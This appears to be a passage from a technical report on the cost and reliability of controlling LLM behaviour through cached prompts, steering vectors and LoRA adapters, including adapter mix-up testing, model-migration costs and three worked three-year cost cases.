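A load test with a single adapter will overestimate what the server can handle, because requests that share adapters run faster. Chen and colleagues' kernel took 42 to 45 microseconds for up to 64 requests when some of them shared adapters. With 64 different adapters, it took 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64. The operator should test with a different adapter for every request as well as with recorded traffic. One customer's rank-64 adapter also makes every step slightly slower for everyone else in the batch.

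A server can handle uneven traffic faster by choosing requests that use the same adapter. Sheng and colleagues call this adapter clustering, and warn that it can increase average latency and divide service unfairly among adapters. A small customer may wait while the server works through a large customer's queue. If small customers' waiting times rise whenever a large customer sends many requests, the operator should limit how long the server may pass over a request.

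The most serious fault is applying one customer's behaviour to another customer's request. If a request finishes and the batch closes up, but the list of row numbers isn't updated to match, every later request in the batch gets its neighbour's vector. The same fault can occur if the server reuses an adapter slot too early, or reuses a cached prompt that carries the effect of another customer's control. The answers remain fluent, so customers may notice only an odd change of tone. Adapters also carry a privacy risk, since one trained on a company's documents may reveal them to another company. OrigaMI doesn't yet strictly separate the memory of methods that run together, which Blum and colleagues say a production system would need.

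An operator can detect such mix-ups by training a few test adapters that each end every answer with a different rare word, then sending them requests at full load, mixed with other traffic. A wrong or missing word reveals a mix-up. For steering, the operator can use test vectors that each push answers towards a different language. The test has to be long, because the fault may occur only when requests finish in a certain order. If it affects one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of catching it, and a test of 30,000 has a 95% chance. On the reference server, 30,000 requests take about 20 minutes and cost about a dollar.

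## Total cost over a deployment: three worked cases

Over a whole deployment, the total cost of a control is

T = U + Nc + MR

where U is the upfront cost, N the number of requests, c the cost that the control adds to each request, M the number of model changes and R the cost of redoing the work at each change.

Suppose a project replaces a prompt with something cheaper to run and saves s dollars a month. If each model lasts L months, the project saves sL dollars before somebody has to redo the work for the next model. If redoing the work costs as much as doing it the first time, the project loses money on every model unless sL at least covers that cost.

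The cases cover three years, with model changes after 12 and 24 months. They use the token prices, GPU rents and grading costs from earlier sections, and an assumed engineering rate of $100 an hour.

### How often models change

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, put the interval between forced model changes at roughly 12 months. They work at Verint, which has more than a dozen products built on language models, mostly models hosted by other companies. One product answers questions for call-centre staff in 5.3 million chats a month, and its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn.

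The team tested 11 possible replacements for the old model. Two couldn't keep to the XML format the product needs, and Qwen3-32B managed it only after the team added examples to the prompt. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to measure how often the automatic graders were wrong. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones, so the team corrected its estimates for these errors. It chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B was right about 10 percentage points more often than the old model.

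At $40 an hour and two minutes an answer, the hand grading would cost about $600, and the team can reuse it at the next change. Engineers' time costs more. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed set of tests. One engineer working full time would cost about $35,000 for the first move and $8,000 for the later one. Even $8,000 is more than three times what a cached 2,000-token prompt costs in a year at a million requests a month.

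An operator with downloaded weights can keep the same model for as long as it likes, so for that operator M can be zero.

### What carries over to the new model

A prompt is text, so it can be used with any model, and it often works. Casey and colleagues tried three ways of rewriting their Claude 3 Haiku prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the original.

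Prompts tuned to one model by a program carry over less reliably. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference. Most had no effect or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Transfers worked better on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 raised accuracy and 16 lowered it. Moving a prompt that has been cut to the bare minimum is riskier. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), one prompt shortened until it only just worked on Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five other models. An operator who trims a prompt to save tokens should therefore keep a copy of the long version.

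Steering vectors have to be extracted again when the model is replaced. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that in very small models, a vector moved between two independently trained models can push behaviour the wrong way unless the user first rotates it into the second model's coordinates. Vectors partly transfer between closely related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained on the chat or maths versions of base models gave those base models 28% to 74% of the gain from their own vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a map that carries vectors from a small model to a larger one in the same family. But extracting a new vector from the old contrastive pairs costs less than a cent, so there is little reason to translate the old one, which would still need a new strength and new tests.

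An adapter often doesn't fit the next model at all. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35 MB adapter for a phone model whose successor has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and a new vocabulary. If the new model has the same shape as the old one, the adapter loads without an error but may work less well. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on four kinds of text, then attached an adapter made for the original model. The adapter worked less well on every updated model than on the original, but each updated model still did better with it than without it.

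In an example from Xu and colleagues, retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each on an A100 takes 8,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,000 at $1.30 an hour. Their method starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the base model, so it needs the weights of both the old and new base models. It gets an adapter ready for service up to 8.9 times as fast as the alternatives they tested.

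*Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that retraining is often impossible because the original training data is no longer available. Customers of a closed model can also lose access to the training service, as OpenAI's customers soon will.

### Converting a prompt into an adapter

An operator whose prompt already works can use it to generate training data for another control method. Ordinary context distillation trains the model on its own prompted answers. But the trained model learns only from text the prompted model wrote, and in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the prompted model would not have made.

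Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the model being trained (the student) write the answers, without the prompt. A frozen copy with the prompt (the teacher) reads each answer and gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training reduces

Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

at each position, where p(t) is the student's probability for token t and q(t) the teacher's. The sum is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

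The training ran for 50 steps of 128 answers, each up to 512 tokens long. The same training would take at most about 15 minutes on an H100 and cost $0.75 for a LoRA adapter on the reference model, with a 500-token prompt and 200-token questions. It needs up to 6,400 questions, which can come from logs, but no written answers.

On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4 without a prompt, 72.2 with one, 75.2 after ordinary distillation and 76.7 after the new kind of distillation. The distilled models probably beat the prompted one because they had been trained on thousands of similar questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so the result is weak evidence about prompts that set a tone or list business rules. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), which trains one adapter per text, found that the adapters did worse than keeping the text in the prompt, even with the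 right adapter selected.

The teacher should stay frozen. When Ye and colleagues updated it together with the student, accuracy on the medical task fell from 56.8 to 50.0 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Putting the old prompt back can also do harm. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 set-ups, then gave the trained models the original prompt again. In 8 of them, accuracy dropped and many correct answers became wrong. This could easily happen during a launch if some of a company's applications still send the old prompt. Training the model to answer the same way with and without the prompt reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and takes one extra forward pass per training step.

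### Converting a prompt into steering

The method in *Steer Like the LLM*, Prompt Steering Replacement, copies what the prompt does to the activations:

1. The model answers questions with an instruction in the prompt. For each personality trait, five instructions, 20 questions and ten attempts give 1,000 answers.
2. A judge model removes answers that don't show the trait or aren't coherent.
3. The software runs each remaining answer through the model with and without the instruction and records both sets of activations.
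4. Training finds a vector v and a gate (w, b) such that h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v comes close to the activations with the instruction.
5. A binary search finds the strength α that gives the wanted level of coherence.

The A-PSR version does this at every layer. The whole process would cost about $4 on the reference model, assuming three passes over 200-token answers. About ten cents of that is for training, and nearly all the rest is for grading.

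*DIAL* (2026) avoids fitting anything to the individual instruction. It trains one adapter that reads the instruction's text and steers the model accordingly. At one layer, the adapter compares a token's activations h with those of the instruction, and produces a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ. If u·h is below τ, it adds (τ − u·h)u to the activations, then adjusts their length. The training target is a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the instruction, in proportion to

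(probability without)^(1−α) × (probability with)^α

At α = 1 the adapter imitates the prompt, and at α = 2 it exaggerates the prompt's effect.

Training on 98,625 instructions took 72.1 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.5 for Gemma 2 9B. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $220 and $300, although the training ran on H200s, which usually cost more than H100s.

| Conversion and test | Cost | Score with the prompt | Score after conversion |
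|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation, medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | $0.75 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Plain difference vector, personality traits, Llama 3.1 8B | About $1 with a search for the strength | 95.7 | 30.2 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers, trained to imitate the prompt, same test | $4 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| A-PSR, same test | $4 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| A-PSR, format instructions, Gemma 2 9B | $4 | 85.7 | 71.3 |
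| *DIAL*, personas, Gemma 2 9B | $300 for all instructions | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| *DIAL*, IFEval, Gemma 2 9B | Same adapter | 72.8 | 53.8 |

Conversion preserves personality well if the method learns from the prompt's effect on the model, but poorly if it uses a plain difference vector. It preserves precise instructions less well. When an instruction required a particular word in a particular place, the prompt succeeded 89.5% of the time and the *DIAL* adapter 10.5%. That adapter's training included every type of instruction in IFEval. On another test, with types that were not in its training, Qwen 2.5 7B followed 38.1% of the instructions with the prompt and 18.7% with the adapter.

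An operator should keep the prompt even after replacing it with fine-tuning. When the base model changes, the new model can use the prompt to generate new training answers, so the operator can retrain without the original data.

### Case 1: a closed model with one long prompt

A company runs the Claude Sonnet 5.5 assistant from the earlier monthly bill, which handles a million requests a month. Its 2,000-token prompt costs $200 a month if caching works and $4,000 without it. A $5,000 project would remove the prompt, and each new model would require another $2,500 of work. Over three years, the project would cost $10,000.

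| Share of requests that read the cache | Prompt cost per month | $5,000 repaid after | Prompt cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | 25 months | $7,200 |
| 99% | $248 | 20 months | $8,900 |
| 90% | $680 | 7 months | $24,500 |
| 50% | $2,600 | 8 weeks | $94,000 |
| No caching | $4,000 | 5 weeks | $144,000 |

The payback times leave out the work of redoing the project when the model changes. With that work included, the project loses money in the first two rows, because the model changes before the project has saved $5,000.

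The answer depends almost entirely on whether the prompt is cached. The five-week payback is a reason to fix the caching before starting any project. Moving a cache breakpoint or a customer's name within the prompt takes an engineer perhaps a day, costs $800 and saves up to $3,800 a month. Few services have a good reason to stay in the bottom row, since a service with enough traffic to spend $4,000 a month on a prompt also has enough to keep its cache entry from expiring. The main exceptions are services whose provider doesn't offer caching or whose prompts differ from user to user.

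The $5,000 figure is also optimistic. None of the conversions above is possible on Sonnet 5.5, because customers can't train it or access its activations. The company would have to move to another model, and at Tursio's figure of two weeks for a practised migration, the move alone would cost $8,000.

### Case 2: an open model with one behaviour

An operator runs the reference model on rented H100s and wants the same behaviour in every answer. The operator can put a 500-token prompt in front of every request, fold steering vectors into the model's biases, or merge an adapter into the weights.

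We assume that writing and testing the prompt takes one day ($800), as does retesting it on a new model. Converting it to vectors or an adapter takes two more days the first time and one more day at each model change. The compute costs only a few dollars. Shared-prefix attention, which reads the prompt's cache once for all requests, takes two days to install. The table gives the three-year cost of the control alone, on GPUs that are always busy.

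| Requests per month | Cached prompt | Cached prompt with shared-prefix attention | Folded vectors or merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2,600 | $4,000 | $5,600 |
| 20 million | $6,000 | $4,100 | $5,600 |
| 100 million | $20,400 | $4,700 | $5,600 |
| 1 billion | $182,400 | $11,200 | $5,600 |

Conversion saves money over an ordinary cached prompt above about 18 million requests a month, or about 9 million if the operator never changes the model. It saves money over shared-prefix attention only above about 220 million. Even at a billion requests a month, the $5,600 difference is about half a percent of the million dollars that the GPUs cost over three years.

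This result depends on traffic and on how busy the GPUs are. By the earlier estimates, one H100 can serve about 65 million requests a month with the cached prompt and 76 million without it. An operator with 20 million requests a month rents one GPU either way, so removing the prompt saves nothing unless other work can use the spare GPU time. The table therefore overstates the savings from conversion for most operators.

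Vectors and adapters cost the same here, so the choice between them depends on quality. The operator can't fold A-PSR's gate into a bias, but can fold in fixed vectors at all 32 layers. These vectors kept most of the prompt's effect on personality traits but did far worse on format instructions, scoring 19.0 on Gemma 2 9B against the prompt's 85.7. Training them on the answers instead of the activations raised the score to 50.4. Folded vectors are a reasonable choice for a friendly tone. If the prompt also sets formats or rules, a distilled adapter is the better candidate, and the operator has to test it on them.

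### Case 3: a platform whose behaviours change every week

A platform serves 512 business customers on the reference model. Each customer changes its instructions once a week, so the platform has to produce about 2,200 controls a month. If the platform receives 10 million requests a month in total, each control is used for about 4,500 requests before the customer replaces it. The server has room for any of the controls, as the earlier memory figures showed.

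Removing a cached 500-token prompt from 4,500 requests saves about two cents. To break even, any other method of control can therefore cost at most about two cents more to derive and test than the prompt does.

| Control | Derive and grade one | 2,200 a month | Serve 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's prompt, cached | $0.06 | $130 | $50 |
| Distilled adapter | $0.81 | $1,800 | $60 |
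| Plain steering vector | $0.94 | $2,100 | Under $0.10 |
| A-PSR | $4 | $8,900 | Under $1 |
| *DIAL* | $0.06, after $220 for each base model | $130 | $3 to $12 |

Each figure in the second column includes automatic grading of 100 test answers, at $0.06. The vector's figure also includes generating the contrastive pairs and grading eight strengths. Five minutes of human review for each new control would add $7,400 a month, whichever method is used. The platform could save most of this by having people check only the controls that fail the automatic test.

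The most important assumption is how long a behaviour stays in use. A plain vector would have to be used for about 39 weeks to recover its extra cost, or nine weeks if the customer's prompt were never cached. A separate adapter would never recover its extra cost, because it costs slightly more to serve than the prompt.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) also describes distilling each prompt separately as impractical because of the training cost and delay. It instead uses a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a prompt in a single forward pass.

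With *DIAL*, a customer's change takes effect as soon as the server has processed the new text. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the server kept 96–99% of its throughput, but with 32 or more requests at once the first token took 17–45% longer to arrive. *DIAL* saves about $40 a month over prompts, which would repay the cost of training in about half a year but not the cost of engineering. Most business customers would still need their prompts, because the adapter follows precise rules much less reliably than a prompt does. Adding the adapter to a prompt can still improve quality. On IFEval, doing so at α = 1 raised Gemma's score from 72.8 to 76.9.

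Moving to a new base model adds little to this platform's costs, because the platform would have replaced all 512 controls within a week anyway. Grading the customers' existing prompts on the new model costs about $30.

Instructions that many customers share and seldom change are better candidates for training. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) distils each long text in a library of skills into its own adapter, which the server loads when a task needs that skill. If 200 customers use the same refund procedure for a year, the platform trains and tests one adapter and spreads the cost over about 47 million requests instead of 4,500.
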